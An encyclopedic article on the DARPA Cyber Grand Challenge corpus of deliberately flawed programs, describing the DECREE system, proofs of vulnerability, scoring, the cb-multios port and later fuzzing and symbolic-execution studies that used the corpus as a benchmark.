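# The DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge programs and their use as a security benchmark

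## The programs DARPA released, 2014 to 2017

The Cyber Grand Challenge corpus is a collection of about 250 small network programs, each with at least one deliberate security flaw. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, commissioned them for a competition that ran from 2014 to 2016. It published the programs with their source code, inputs that trigger the flaws, and tests of normal behaviour. Researchers then used the corpus as a benchmark for tools that find or repair security flaws. The programs' developers listed the flaws they planted, and anyone can use this list, which security researchers call ground truth, to count what a tool finds and what it misses. Ordinary software makes a poor benchmark for such tools because nobody has a full list of its flaws.

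The Cyber Grand Challenge was a tournament for fully automated systems. Each system had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, prove that the flaws were real and repair the programs without breaking them, with no human help once an event had begun. At the qualifying event on June 3, 2015, teams had 24 hours to work through 131 challenges, according to the *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, a catalogue by Lunge Technology, one of the firms that wrote the programs. At the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, seven finalists' systems attacked and defended 82 challenges over 96 rounds.

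### Why the programs had to be new

DARPA (2014) wanted each system to use only what it learned from its own analysis during the contest, so it ordered programs that ran on no existing operating system and used no existing protocol. A team that expected a well-known web server could have studied it for months and stored the results. In DARPA's *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, the organisers told authors to imitate real tasks such as file transfer or remote login, barred real protocols, and severely restricted the reuse of code between programs. Lunge Technology points to two benefits: studying one program doesn't help with another, and a flaw found in one harms nobody. Because the programs had no real users, it was also safe to publish working attacks.

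Contractors wrote the programs for DARPA. *cb-multios* (El-Faramawi and Maggiore, 2016), the port of the corpus to ordinary operating systems, credits NARF Industries, Kaprica Security, Cromulence and Lunge Technology, among others. DARPA warned the contractors against programs so hard that they would stop every competitor or so easy that they would measure nothing. It asked for a range from challenging to beyond the state of the art, and it ran each submission against existing analysis tools. So the contractors were aiming at the limits of the automated tools of around 2015, which matters when someone runs a much later tool on the same programs.

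### DECREE

DARPA released the operating system for the programs, DECREE (DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment), on June 3, 2014. It is a stripped-down derivative of Linux for 32-bit Intel processors, with its own format for executable files. The deepest cut is in the system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it needs something from outside its own memory. Linux has hundreds. DECREE has seven, which Shellphish (2015), one of the finalist teams, matched to their Unix counterparts:

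| DECREE call | Unix counterpart | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| terminate | exit | end the program |
| transmit | write | send data |
| receive | read | take in data |
| fdwait | select | wait until a channel is ready |
| allocate | mmap | obtain memory |
| deallocate | munmap | give memory back |
| random | (none listed) | obtain random bytes |

With only these calls, a program cannot open a file, start a thread or share memory with another program. Each incoming connection starts a fresh copy of the program, which ends when the connection closes. Legitimate Business Syndicate, which ran the human hacking contest at the DEF CON conference, compares a DECREE program to a mathematical function because it executes the same instructions every time it has the same starting conditions and input. A judge can therefore check a claimed flaw by running the input again. DECREE does not randomise the addresses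 of a program's memory or stop the processor from executing data as code. Without these two common defences, the same flaw is easier to exploit than on an ordinary Linux machine.

A single challenge may consist of several binaries, which start together with communication channels already open between them. DARPA allowed this so that authors could include flaws that depend on the timing of separate processes. One of these multi-binary challenges, by Joe Rogers of Cromulence, implements a miniature network protocol. Lunge Technology describes one of its binaries as running an echo service, a source of random characters and a password generator.

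### Memory corruption and two ways of finding it

DARPA asked for traditional memory corruption flaws, in which input makes a program read or write memory it should not. The corpus is written in C and C++, which leave it to the programmer to check that data fits the space reserved for it. If a program reserves room for 64 characters and copies in 100, the other 36 overwrite whatever lies next in memory. On the stack, where a running function keeps its variables, that may include the return address, the location where the processor resumes once the function ends. Junk in the return address usually crashes the program, but the developers of S2E, a program-analysis platform, explain that an attacker who controls the value can pick input that sends the processor to malicious code.

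Fuzzing, the blunter way to look for such flaws, runs the program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which most studies of the corpus extend or use as a baseline, also tracks which paths each input takes and keeps the inputs that take new ones. This works well while many different inputs lead deeper into the program, but badly when the program compares four bytes of input with one exact value, because a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries.

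Symbolic execution gets past that comparison with little difficulty. It treats the input as a set of unknowns, collects the conditions along a chosen path and uses an equation solver to find values that satisfy them. But a program can have too many paths for any tool to explore. A loop that makes a yes-or-no check on each of 100 characters can have 2^100 of them. Stephens, Grosen and colleagues (2016), in *Driller*, added selective symbolic execution to a fuzzer and tested the combination on qualifier programs from the corpus.

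### The parts of a challenge: CADET_00001

CADET_00001, one of the first samples DARPA released, is a palindrome detector. A West Point cadet wrote it during a summer internship in 2014, as his first program in C. According to Lunge Technology's *Qualifying Event Style Sample Challenge*, the program sets aside 64 bytes on the stack for network input but reads up to 128 bytes at a time. The developers of angr, a toolkit for symbolic execution, use it as a beginner's example.

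The source code comes with the compiled binary, and the same source files can also be used to build the patched version. In DARPA's *Building a Challenge Binary*, the organisers told authors to mark each flaw with a compiler switch. Turning the switch on builds the patched program instead of the vulnerable one. The two versions of the palindrome detector need to differ only in how many bytes the program accepts.

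The author's **description** explains the service, the flaw and any features meant to make the flaw hard for a machine to find. It also gives the flaw's class in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses that the non-profit MITRE maintains. CADET_00001 falls under CWE-121, stack-based buffer overflow. DARPA gave the competing teams a list of 39 such classes as a starting point, including using memory after it has been released and arithmetic that wraps around past the largest number. For the 2016 final, authors also rated each flaw easy, medium or hard to discover, to prove and to fix. These ratings, which DARPA called subjective, reflect what the authors expected before any system had tried.

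A **proof of vulnerability** (PoV) is an input or program that demonstrates the flaw. Here, text long enough to run past the 64 bytes and into the return address is enough. A **poll** tests whether the program still does its normal job, which for a palindrome detector means sending it text and checking the answer. For the final, authors described each program's protocol as a graph of states, and a generator walked the graph to produce conversations with known correct replies. Each generator had to be able to produce at least a million distinct polls.

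DARPA's build process then tested both versions of each challenge. Both had to pass every poll, and every PoV had to crash the vulnerable version but not the patched one. A challenge that passed therefore has a flaw that network input can reach and a patch that preserves the tested behaviour.

It is less certain that the program authors listed every flaw. Three days before the final, the security firm Trail of Bits published *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016), in which it expressed "very high confidence" that people had found all the flaws in the programs. But according to *Cyber Grand Challenge*, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's archive of the event, the competing systems detected and fixed unintended flaws as well as intended ones. The authors' lists are best read as a minimum, and a tool that reports something outside them is not necessarily wrong.

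The port replaces DARPA's serial numbers with common names, and its instructions use a challenge called Palindrome as an example. That name fits CADET_00001 and CADET_00003 equally well. Lunge Technology's *Final Event Style Sample Challenge* describes CADET_00003, the later sample, in the same words used for CADET_00001, with the same 64-byte buffer and the same overflow. A result for "Palindrome" therefore does not identify the serial number by itself, though both samples have a very easy flaw.

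### What counted as proof

In the 2015 qualifier, a proof of vulnerability (PoV) was a script of data to send to a program. It only had to crash the program with one of three faults that typically follow memory corruption: an access to forbidden memory, an illegal instruction or a bus error.

The 2016 final had a stricter requirement, and DARPA's *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE* defines two ways to meet it. A type 1 PoV must show control of the processor. It first declares which bits it can set, at least 20 of 32, in both the instruction pointer (the register that holds the address of the next instruction) and one general-purpose register. The referee's software then issues values for those bits, and the PoV must make the target program crash with exactly those values in the two registers. A lucky crash would match 20 bits in one register about once in a million tries, and it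 would have to match the bits in both.

A type 2 PoV must leak a secret. Every program in the final had a page of 4,096 random bytes at a fixed address, with new contents for each connection, and the PoV had to report any four consecutive bytes from it. Type 2 PoVs can therefore demonstrate flaws that a fuzzer would miss if it detected only crashes, because a program can send back more memory than it should and keep running normally.

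In the final, the referee issued its values during the attack, so a PoV had to be a program that could respond to them. Lunge Technology's *Overview of released samples* notes that the PoV supplied with EAGLE_00005, another sample, chose between the two PoV types while running.

### Grading a repair

A repair that rejects all input blocks every PoV, and an untouched program passes every poll. Either test alone is easy to cheat, so DARPA multiplied them. The qualifier's score for each challenge was

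score = availability × security × evaluation.

Availability runs from 0 to 1. It is the lower of the share of polls the repaired program passes and a performance figure that starts to fall once the file grows by more than 40%, or running time or memory use by more than 10%. Losses lower the score more than proportionally. Security is 1 + (R + C)/2, where R is the fraction of DARPA's own PoVs that the repair blocks, and C is 1 if no competitor's PoV succeeds against it and 0 otherwise. The exception is that security is 0 when R is 0. Evaluation is 2 if the team's own PoV works on the original program and 1 otherwise. The three scores are multiplied, so a perfect entry scores 1 × 2 × 2 = 4.

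The results for one qualifier program, NRFIN_00026, show how the parts interact. Lunge Technology's *Qualifier Challenge* lists no team that proved the flaw in the original, so evaluation was 1 throughout, and the formula gives the availability behind each score:

| Team | DARPA's PoVs blocked | Score | Implied availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSDS | 100% | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| Shellphish | 0.6% | 1.0 | about 1.0 |
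| Trail of Bits | 98.9% | 0.76 | 0.38 |

The Trail of Bits repair blocked nearly all the PoVs but ranked below a repair that blocked almost none, because it had damaged the program's function or made the program too slow or too large. When the corpus is used to test automatic repair, reporting only the share of PoVs blocked would reverse the order of these two repairs.

### How many programs there are

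Lunge Technology puts the corpus at 250 applications. The qualifier had 131 and the final had 82. Lunge does not break down the other 37, though its catalogue also includes the practice samples. Trail of Bits mentions games, content management systems and image processors among the programs, and Lunge Technology's *Challenge Information* describes a packet radio receiver that decodes a signal into text messages.

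Other authors give totals of 200 or 296 programs, but neither DARPA's documents nor Lunge's catalogue accounts for those figures. The total depends on what is counted. Some challenges consist of several binaries, so a count of binaries is higher than a count of challenges, while a count of working programs in the port omits those that do not build. The folder layout adds to the confusion because GrammaTech's *cgc-cbs*, a copy of DARPA's public repository, keeps the final's challenges in the same folder as the samples. A study that reports a share of "the corpus" therefore needs to state the total it used.

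### Publication

DARPA released the samples first, from 2014, to show competitors what to expect. They included the cadet's palindrome detector and LUNGE_00002, which recreates MS08-067, a Windows flaw that Microsoft patched in 2008. In LUNGE_00002, the flaw can be triggered only when a complex precondition is met. Two other samples demonstrated challenges with several binaries.

DARPA had planned to publish nearly everything from the qualifier: source code, PoVs, polls, recordings of network traffic and the competitors' repaired programs. The top 13 teams' submissions came out shortly after the event. DARPA released data from the final with less publicity. On April 4, 2017, Dan Guido of Trail of Bits wrote to the Dailydave mailing list that DARPA had not yet released the raw data. David Manouchehri (2017) replied six days later that some of it had been online for months, including about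 20,000 repaired binaries.

Lunge Technology's catalogue also dates from April 2017. It has a page for each challenge, with the author's description and the competitors' results. Pages for challenges from the final also include execution traces of the PoVs. MIT Lincoln Laboratory now hosts a copy of the catalogue, along with the downloadable data, DARPA's testing tools and the DECREE virtual machines, all free for research use.

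## The port to Linux, macOS and Windows, from 2016

In early 2016, anyone who wanted to run the challenge binaries had to install DECREE first. The competing teams had spent years fitting their tools to it, but most program-analysis tools are built for Linux, macOS or Windows and need an ordinary executable file, a standard C library and the host's own system calls. The system call numbers also conflict. Legitimate Business Syndicate lists transmit, the DECREE call that sends data, as number 2, which on 32-bit Linux is fork, the call that copies the running program.

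Two interns at Trail of Bits, Kareem El-Faramawi and Loren Maggiore, ported the programs with help from their colleagues Artem Dinaburg, Peter Goodman, Ryan Stortz and Jay Little. The repository, cb-multios, dates from August 2015, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The firm announced the port on August 1, 2016. The programs ran on Linux and macOS first, and Windows support came later.

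### How the port works

Converting the compiled binary can bring a DECREE program to Linux without changing its source code. *libcgc-x86*, by the GitHub user insuyun, compiles the program with DARPA's own tools and then converts the result to ELF, the Linux format for executables. The converted version lacks the secret page of random bytes that type 2 PoVs have to leak, and insuyun recommends cb-multios as the better alternative.

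The interns recompiled the source code for each operating system instead. Trail of Bits reports that the interns needed several attempts to find a method that changed little of the original code.

They first compiled every source file without the standard headers, which tell a C compiler what the system's library offers. They could do this because DECREE has no standard library, so each challenge includes its own versions of everyday functions, such as those that copy text. A setting also stops the compiler from substituting its built-in versions.

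Next they wrote a replacement for libcgc, the library that programs use to make DECREE's seven system calls. Most of the calls have close Unix counterparts, so the new library can pass those requests to the host system. On Linux, for example, it turns allocate into mmap. The library also reserves the secret page at its fixed address and fills it with random bytes before the program's main function starts.

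CMake, a tool that writes build instructions for many compilers and operating systems, replaced DARPA's build system. It compiles each challenge once with the patch switched off and once with it on. It builds each binary separately if a challenge has several, and it also compiles the PoVs that are programs.

The build settings turn off several protections that DECREE didn't have. On Linux, the processor can execute data on the stack, and the compiler leaves out stack cookies, check values that reveal an overwritten return address. On Windows, the settings also turn off address randomisation. The Linux settings leave randomisation to the machine, so an attack that relies on a fixed stack address can work on DECREE and fail on an ordinary Linux computer.

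The rest of the work was minor fixes for particular compilers and libraries. If a challenge still didn't build, the developers moved it to a folder of disabled challenges. The build file now also reads separate exclusion lists for Linux, macOS and two Windows compilers, so the number of working challenges depends on the operating system and sometimes on the compiler.

### Running the polls and PoVs

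DARPA's test program, cb-test, used a server to launch each challenge and sent polls and PoVs to the challenge over a network. The interns removed the server, so everything runs on one machine. They also dropped the check that a file is a valid DECREE binary and shortened the pauses and time limits. A wrapper script, tester.py, runs the tests on all challenges or only selected ones and can save the results as a spreadsheet.

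The tests follow DARPA's rules for polls and PoVs, although the port's developers promise only that a PoV will crash the unpatched version in many cases. The tester checks the registers that a type 1 PoV has to control by reading the core dump, a file in which the operating system saves a crashed process's memory and registers.

The user has to turn on core dumps before running these tests. Without them, the tester can't verify a type 1 PoV even if the program crashes as it should. Turning them on takes a command or two on Linux and macOS. On Windows, it takes a registry change that also disables the system's error-reporting dialog, so the developers suggest using a virtual machine.

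### The 2016 case for a shared benchmark

Trail of Bits presented the port as a way to settle arguments about which security tools were best. The firm took as its model SAT solving, the search for values that make a logical formula true. That field and machine learning had both advanced quickly once researchers had standard benchmarks and regular competitions, and the firm expected security tools to do the same.

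The firm proposed comparing tools by how many flaws they found, how many they found per unit of time or memory, which categories they missed, and how much their results varied with their settings. It also wanted to use the corpus to evaluate defences, since the corpus includes polls, patches and performance tests. A researcher could measure how many PoVs a defence such as stack cookies stops, how much it slows the program down, and how it compares with a real patch.

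Earlier test suites, such as the US National Security Agency's Juliet, consist largely of short pieces of flawed code. Trail of Bits argued that a useful tool has to cope with whole programs in which flaws are rare. In *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025) came to a similar view of Juliet when they needed a benchmark for both fuzzers and static analysers, which examine code without running it. Most of Juliet's flawed samples simply crash when run or take no input, so a fuzzer has nothing to do. Only two benchmarks met their requirements: the corpus and Magma, a set of 112 real bugs that its developers put back into seven open-source programs. They considered the corpus less realistic than Magma.

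Counting the flaws a tool finds also takes more work than the 2016 proposal implies. The corpus lacks built-in detectors like Magma's, which record which bug an input has triggered. Hassler and colleagues had to inspect the crashes by hand, so they ran only one fuzzer on the corpus, compared with 13 on Magma.

The firm also proposed comparing source-code tools with binary tools, but DECREE complicates that comparison. Flawfinder, a static analyser in the 2025 study, looks for risky functions from the standard C library. It did poorly on the corpus because the programs rarely use that library, so its low score is weak evidence of how it would do on ordinary C code.

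### Are all the flaws known?

The firm preferred the corpus to open-source programs with added bugs partly because it believed that people had found every flaw in the corpus. The unintended flaws found in the competition are evidence against that belief. *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017), a study of how untrained people can help automated bug finders, claims only that the corpus allows measurement "with some degree of certainty", because unknown vulnerabilities might also be present.

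An incomplete list is still usable if a study counts only the listed flaws. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (Paaßen, Surminski et al., 2021) used challenges with one known vulnerability each and ran every crashing input on both the vulnerable and the patched version. If only the vulnerable version crashes, the input has almost certainly triggered the listed flaw. An unlisted flaw is usually in both versions and crashes both, so this check filters it out. The count of known flaws stays accurate, but a tool gets no credit for finding a new one.

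### What the port left difficult

The port was meant to open the corpus to existing tools, and KLEE, a widely used symbolic executor, was an obvious candidate. KLEE works on bitcode, an intermediate form that LLVM-based compilers produce between source code and machine code, rather than on finished binaries. Early attempts to run it on the port ran into several obstacles, and Poeplau and Francillon later published patches for some of them in *Systematic Comparison of Symbolic Execution Systems* (2019).

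| Obstacle | What changed later |
|---|---|
| KLEE needs a main function with the standard arguments. Most challenges had a main with none, and some used the first argument for the secret page's address. | The port's developers changed main as part of their work on Windows. |
| Many challenges define names, such as stdin, that also exist in the C library KLEE uses. | The developers added the prefix cgc_ to the challenges' own names. |
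| The port builds 32-bit programs, and building KLEE itself for 32 bits is laborious. | The port gained a 64-bit option. |
| The port gets memory through mmap, which KLEE did not model. | Poeplau and Francillon added partial support to KLEE and replaced mmap in the port's allocate call. |
| The normal build produces no bitcode. | Poeplau and Francillon used wllvm, a compiler wrapper that saves it. |

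The developers made the first two fixes on a separate branch of the repository. The main build file now covers Windows, which suggests that they merged the branch. Frama-C, an analysis tool for C code, has a copy of the challenge Monster_Game with function names such as cgc_place_marker, which is further evidence of the merge.

Even before these fixes, KLEE could handle Palindrome, the simplest challenge, which does not use the secret page and has no conflicting names. After some changes to the build and to Palindrome's main function, KLEE found the stack overflow almost immediately. The early problems therefore came mostly from preparing the programs, so a tool's failure to run on the port in those years is weak evidence about its ability to find flaws.

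Many tools take a plain file as input and can't use the supplied PoVs directly, so Poeplau and Francillon wrote a converter that extracts the bytes a PoV sends. The converter fails when a PoV uses the program's replies to decide what to send next, because the contents of the file are fixed in advance.

#### 32-bit and 64-bit builds

By default the port builds 32-bit programs, as DECREE did. From macOS 10.14, Apple's development tools need an extra package to do this, and macOS 10.15, released in 2019, can't run 32-bit programs. Macs running 10.15 or later need the 64-bit build, which the port's developers have tested only on Linux.

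A 64-bit build can also change the flaws. Hassler and colleagues describe a Magma bug in which a user-supplied number overflows 32 bits on a 32-bit system. On a 64-bit system, the program first widens the number to 64 bits, so it never overflows, and none of the 13 fuzzers in the study triggered the bug. The same could happen to any challenge whose flaw depends on the size of a number or a memory address.

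Poeplau and Francillon warn that a different architecture may affect whether some challenges are exploitable. This didn't matter for their study, which only needed a stable set of programs to execute. They ran 64-bit builds of the port in KLEE and Qsym, another symbolic executor, and the original DECREE binaries in angr and S2E. Mixing builds this way would be a serious problem for a study that counts flaws, because a tool could miss a flaw only because its build no longer has it.

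The safest check is to run the supplied tests on the exact build a study will use. Paaßen and colleagues did this, keeping only challenges that passed every test, including the PoV, on their servers. They also required a single binary and a type 1 flaw, which left 42 programs. Because of these extra conditions, 42 is not an estimate of how many challenges work in the port.

### GrammaTech's fork

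The software company GrammaTech made its own version for people who want to compile the same program in many ways. This version is based on DARPA's repository of samples and adds DARPA's testing tools, parts of the Trail of Bits libcgc and GrammaTech's own changes for other processors. GrammaTech has used it to build challenges for x86-32, x86-64 and ARMv7, the 32-bit ARM design found in many phones and embedded devices.

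The fork keeps DARPA's serial numbers, such as CROMU_00003. Its build script takes the compiler and its settings as arguments, so changing either takes a single command. The fork also keeps the program that launches challenges for testing and the generator that produces polls. Outside users will probably need the generator, because the instructions for the ready-made polls point to an archive at what appears to be an internal GrammaTech path.

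Flores-Montoya and Schulte (2019), in *Datalog Disassembly*, used the fork to test a tool that turns binaries back into assembly code that can be built again. They excluded programs that failed to compile or failed all their tests, and compiled the remaining 69 with seven compilers at six optimisation settings. This produced 42 versions of each program, or 2,898 binaries in total, a variety that the original DECREE binaries could not have provided.

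Some of the binaries Flores-Montoya and Schulte built failed some of their tests even before the tool was run on them. They therefore required each rebuilt binary to match the results of its original, including the failures. They discarded 33 binaries whose test results changed from one run to the next. DECREE's designers had worked to rule out such variation, so researchers using ordinary Linux should run the tests more than once before attributing a failure to a tool.

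### Maintenance

Wiens (2017) wrote in *CGC Wrapup Video*, an August message to the Dailydave mailing list, that Trail of Bits was maintaining the port and aimed to have it build on many platforms. He called the corpus, with its exploits, patches and polls, one of the contest's best legacies.

Work on cb-multios has since slowed or stopped. When Ecosyste.ms checked the repository in March 2025, the last change had been made on June 29, 2023, 27 issues were open, and the owners had not archived it. The MIT licence lets anyone copy and modify the code.

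The repository has no numbered releases, so "cb-multios" can mean any state of the code since the port began, and the exclusion lists and fixes have changed over that time. To repeat an experiment, a researcher needs the exact revision identifier. Paaßen and colleagues supplied theirs, e50a030.

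## Tests of fuzzers and program-analysis tools, and whether they carry over to real software

In February 2016, about six months before the final, members of the Shellphish team published their results for Driller, which combines AFL with symbolic execution. They ran AFL and Driller for up to 24 hours each per program and counted the programs each tool crashed. Later studies of the corpus have mostly used the same method with different tools and selections of programs.

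### Driller, 2016

Driller starts by running AFL alone. AFL counts a path as new if it includes a new jump from one block of code to another, or runs a loop a markedly different number of times. Driller treats AFL as stuck once AFL has tried a certain number of changes, proportional to the input's length, without causing a new jump. Driller then gives angr, the symbolic execution toolkit, the inputs that AFL has kept.

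angr follows each of these inputs through the program. It fixes every input byte at its actual value, which leaves only one path to follow and avoids the usual explosion in the number of paths. At each branch, angr checks whether going the other way would cause a jump that AFL has never seen. If it would, angr lifts the fixed values and solves for an input that goes that way. AFL takes the new inputs and resumes fuzzing, and the cycle repeats until the program crashes or the time runs out.

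Neither AFL nor symbolic execution alone crashed the qualifier program NRFIN_00017, which tests designs for electrical circuits, but alternating between them did. The program's input must include one of two 32-bit numbers, 13,980 or 809,110, to select a mode. AFL got stuck at this check after reaching only 58 blocks of code, so angr took over and solved for both numbers using symbolic execution. After a second handover, AFL reached another 271 blocks by itself. A third gave it the exact values that add a circuit breaker to the design, and AFL then triggered the flaw in the code for breakers. This took about two and a quarter hours.

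Stephens and colleagues tested 126 of the 131 qualifier challenges, leaving out the five that consist of several binaries. Each program had four processor cores for fuzzing, and all the programs shared another 64 for symbolic execution.

| Method | Programs crashed, of 126 |
|---|---|
| Symbolic execution alone | 16 |
| AFL alone | 68 |
| Driller | 77 |

Driller crashed nine more programs than AFL, a gain of 13% (the paper gives 12%). Symbolic execution alone also crashed three of the nine, so only six needed the combination. AFL got stuck on 41 programs, and angr found new inputs for only 13 of them. On those 13, AFL found most of the jumps seen (57%) by mutating angr's inputs. AFL's first run had produced 28%, and angr's inputs themselves added 15%.

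AFL alone crashed more than half of the programs, and neither tool crashed 49 of them, so the results for AFL and Driller differ on nine programs. Driller's total of 77 matches that of the qualifier's top-scoring team, but Stephens and colleagues call this comparison only indicative because they had extra time to prepare and could refine Driller as they developed it.

### Help from untrained people, 2017

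Symbolic execution can find an input that passes a check, but it can't identify a program's purpose. A person who recognises a chess program, for example, will try a legal move. HaCRS (Human-assisted Cyber Reasoning System) adds this kind of human knowledge to the system Shellphish had built for the competition.

Its developers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to use the programs and reach code that no earlier input had reached. The workers saw the author's description of the program, records of earlier sessions, suggested inputs, and a list of messages that nobody had yet made the program print. AFL then mutated the workers' inputs. More than 300 people took part, and the experiments cost about $2,000 in total.

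*Rise of the HaCRS* covers only the 85 challenges that use text or whose input the system could present as text, because its human workers needed something they could read.

| Method | Programs crashed, of 85 |
|---|---|
| AFL alone | 28 |
| AFL with symbolic execution | 36 |
| AFL with human help | 48 |
| AFL with both | 56 |

The workers did not crash any programs by themselves. Five computer science students also took part, and they crashed one program by creating a variable with a blank name. People mainly helped by giving AFL better starting inputs. One challenge, KPRCA_00052, takes pizza orders and expects the crust first, then the cheese, then the toppings. The automated tools reached 19% of its code, while the workers reached 52%. But on the six programs that required technical knowledge and had little everyday meaning, human help did not increase AFL's median coverage.

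Some of the human advantage may come from the set-up. The workers could read descriptions that the automated tools didn't use. Without human input, the system started AFL from the single word "fuzz", although the corpus includes realistic conversations with every program. Starting from those might have closed part of the gap.

### Tree search, 2021

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary Mutation-based Fuzzing as Monte Carlo Tree Search*, changed only the way a fuzzer chooses which input to mutate next. AFL prefers small inputs that run quickly. Their fuzzer, AlphaFuzz, arranges the inputs in a family tree, where each input is a child of the one it came from. AlphaFuzz starts at the root and keeps moving to the child with the highest score until it reaches an input with no children. Every parent also has a copy of itself among its children, so AlphaFuzz can choose it again. The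 score is

score = q/n + k × √(ln N / n).

Here q is the number of program branches that this child and its descendants cover but its siblings don't. The fuzzer has chosen this child n times and its parent N times, and k is a constant, usually about 1.41. The first term favours families that have already led to new code, and the second favours those the fuzzer has rarely chosen.

Suppose the fuzzer has chosen a parent 20 times. One child has 10 branches of its own after 10 choices, and another has 2 after 2 choices. The first term is 1 for both, but the full scores are about 1.8 and 2.7, so AlphaFuzz picks the second child, which it has tried less often.

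Zhao and colleagues tested fuzzers on Linux versions of 188 challenges from the qualifier and the final. They left out challenges with several binaries and programs on which AFL didn't work. They ran each fuzzer ten times for 24 hours, starting from the example inputs that came with the challenges. Over the ten runs, AlphaFuzz found 87 flaws and AFL found 83.

The difference comes from flaws that are hard to trigger. Both fuzzers found 83 flaws in at least three of the ten runs, and AlphaFuzz found four more in exactly two runs. A researcher who ran each fuzzer only once could easily have seen no difference, or a small one in AFL's favour.

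### Different subsets of the corpus

All three studies used AFL as a baseline, so its results should be roughly comparable if the choice of programs doesn't matter much.

| Study | Programs tested | AFL's result | Result per 100 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephens and colleagues | 126 from the qualifier | 68 programs crashed | 54 |
| *Rise of the HaCRS* | 85 usable as text | 28 programs crashed | 33 |
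| Zhao and colleagues | 188 from both events | 83 flaws over ten runs | 44 |

The benefit of a technique also varies between studies. Symbolic execution raised AFL's total by 13% in the study of 126 programs and by 29% in the study of 85. The studies also differ in their starting inputs, computing power and number of runs, so the choice of programs is only one possible cause. But if two new tools scored 45% and 55% on different selections of programs, a reader couldn't tell which tool was better.

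Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) found even larger differences when they reviewed 32 fuzzing papers in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*. They put the corpus at 296 programs, one of the totals that DARPA's documents don't explain. Driller was tested on 126 of them. VUzzer, a fuzzer that rewards inputs for reaching deeper code, was tested on 63. Steelix, which tracks how much of a required value an input already matches, was tested on 17, less than 6% of the stated total. Developers can have good reasons to leave programs out, such as a tool's inability to handle several binaries. Publishing results for each program would at least let readers compare two tools on the programs used to test both.

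### Countable flaws in small programs

Klees and colleagues found problems in the experiments of all 32 papers. One of the most common was counting crashes instead of bugs. Many inputs can trigger the same bug, so researchers use automatic filters to remove duplicates. To test these filters, Klees and colleagues fuzzed cxxfilt, a real Unix utility, and checked which later patches stopped each crash. More than 57,000 crashing inputs that AFL's filter had treated as distinct came from just nine bugs.

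Klees and colleagues valued the corpus because its flaws are known, which avoids this problem. They also discussed its main alternative, LAVA-M, which consists of four Unix utilities with automatically injected flaws. Hassler and colleagues later had to inspect the corpus's crashes by hand, so Klees and colleagues overstated its convenience when they wrote that a telltale sign in both benchmarks shows which flaw an input has triggered. Matching crashes to flaws is still manageable, because most challenges have few listed flaws and each challenge has a patched version to test against.

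Fuzzing results also vary by chance from run to run. Klees and colleagues compared AFL with AFLFast, a variant that spends more time on rarely taken paths, on a utility called nm. In one pair of runs, AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast about 800, but over 30 runs the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. Klees and colleagues recommended repeating runs of at least 24 hours and testing the difference statistically. The Driller paper gives one total per method, so it is hard to know how much Driller's nine-program lead would vary across repeated runs.

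They mainly doubted whether good results on the corpus would extend to ordinary software. The qualifier programs average only 1,774 lines of code, and many use simple text protocols like those of telnet, an old remote-login service. They also suggested adding a part that changes regularly, because developers have an incentive to tune their tools to a fixed public benchmark. They still listed the corpus as a suitable target, along with LAVA-M and old versions of real programs whose bugs have since been fixed, but they leaned towards the real programs.

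### How closely the flaws resemble real ones

In 2018, Klees and colleagues knew of no independent study of how realistic either benchmark was. In *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (2020), Geng, Li and colleagues compared 119 flaws from 93 challenges with 80 published vulnerabilities from 40 open-source products. For each flaw, they ran an input that triggered it, recorded which lines of code were executed, and studied by hand the conditions the input had to meet.

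| Measure | Corpus | Real software | LAVA-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required value is a single character | 40% | 51% | 8% |
| Required value is a text string | 29% | 26% | none |
| Required value is a signed 32-bit integer | 21.5% | 17% | 92% |
| Program transforms the input on the way | 40% | 61.8% | 0% |
| Average complexity score | 5.2 | 8.1 | 8.6 |

The first three rows describe the values that an input must match to reach the flaw. A fuzzer can guess a single character in a few hundred tries, while a 32-bit integer may take billions. LAVA-M therefore gives a large advantage to tools that solve integer comparisons, such as symbolic executors. The mix of value types in the corpus is much closer to that of real software.

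The CGC corpus is less realistic in how its programs process input before comparing it with an expected value. Real programs more often convert the input to another type or do arithmetic on it first. A tool that copies the expected value straight into the input will fail in such cases, so the corpus may make this shortcut look more effective than it is. The corpus also has simpler logic than real software, as measured by a complexity score that rises with the number of decisions in the code. LAVA-M scores about as high as real software on this measure because its four utilities are real programs.

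The corpus is closer than LAVA-M to real software in what triggers a flaw once an input reaches the flawed code. In LAVA-M, the program crashes as soon as the input matches the required value. Flaws in the corpus and in real software usually need a further condition, such as an input longer than the space reserved for it, or an earlier step that freed memory the program is about to use.

#### Types of flaw

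Geng and colleagues also compared the types of flaw in the corpus with the five most common memory corruption types in a public vulnerability catalogue.

| Type | Corpus | Real software |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 11.7% | 76.3% |
| Out-of-bounds write | 37.8% | 3.4% |
| Out-of-bounds read | 22.7% | 8.6% |
| Null-pointer dereference | 20.2% | 5.0% |
| Use after free | 7.6% | 6.7% |

They saw this as a great difference, but much of it could come from labelling. A buffer overflow that writes past the end of its space is also an out-of-bounds write, so cataloguers can use either term. The first three types make up about 72% of the corpus flaws and 88% of the real ones. The clearer difference is that null-pointer dereferences, where a program tries to use memory at an address that means "nothing", are four times as common in the corpus. They usually crash a program without giving an attacker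 control of it, so a tool can score well on them without finding anything very dangerous.

#### The modified benchmark

To see whether such differences affect test results, Geng and colleagues modified base64, one of the LAVA-M utilities, and ran AFL on each version five times for five hours. AFL found many more crashes when the required values were a realistic mix, because the mix included single characters, which are easy to guess. When the program transformed its input, AFL found no crashes, but it had found so few in the original that the drop wasn't statistically significant. With both changes, the number of crashes fell between those for the two single-change versions and differed significantly from the original.

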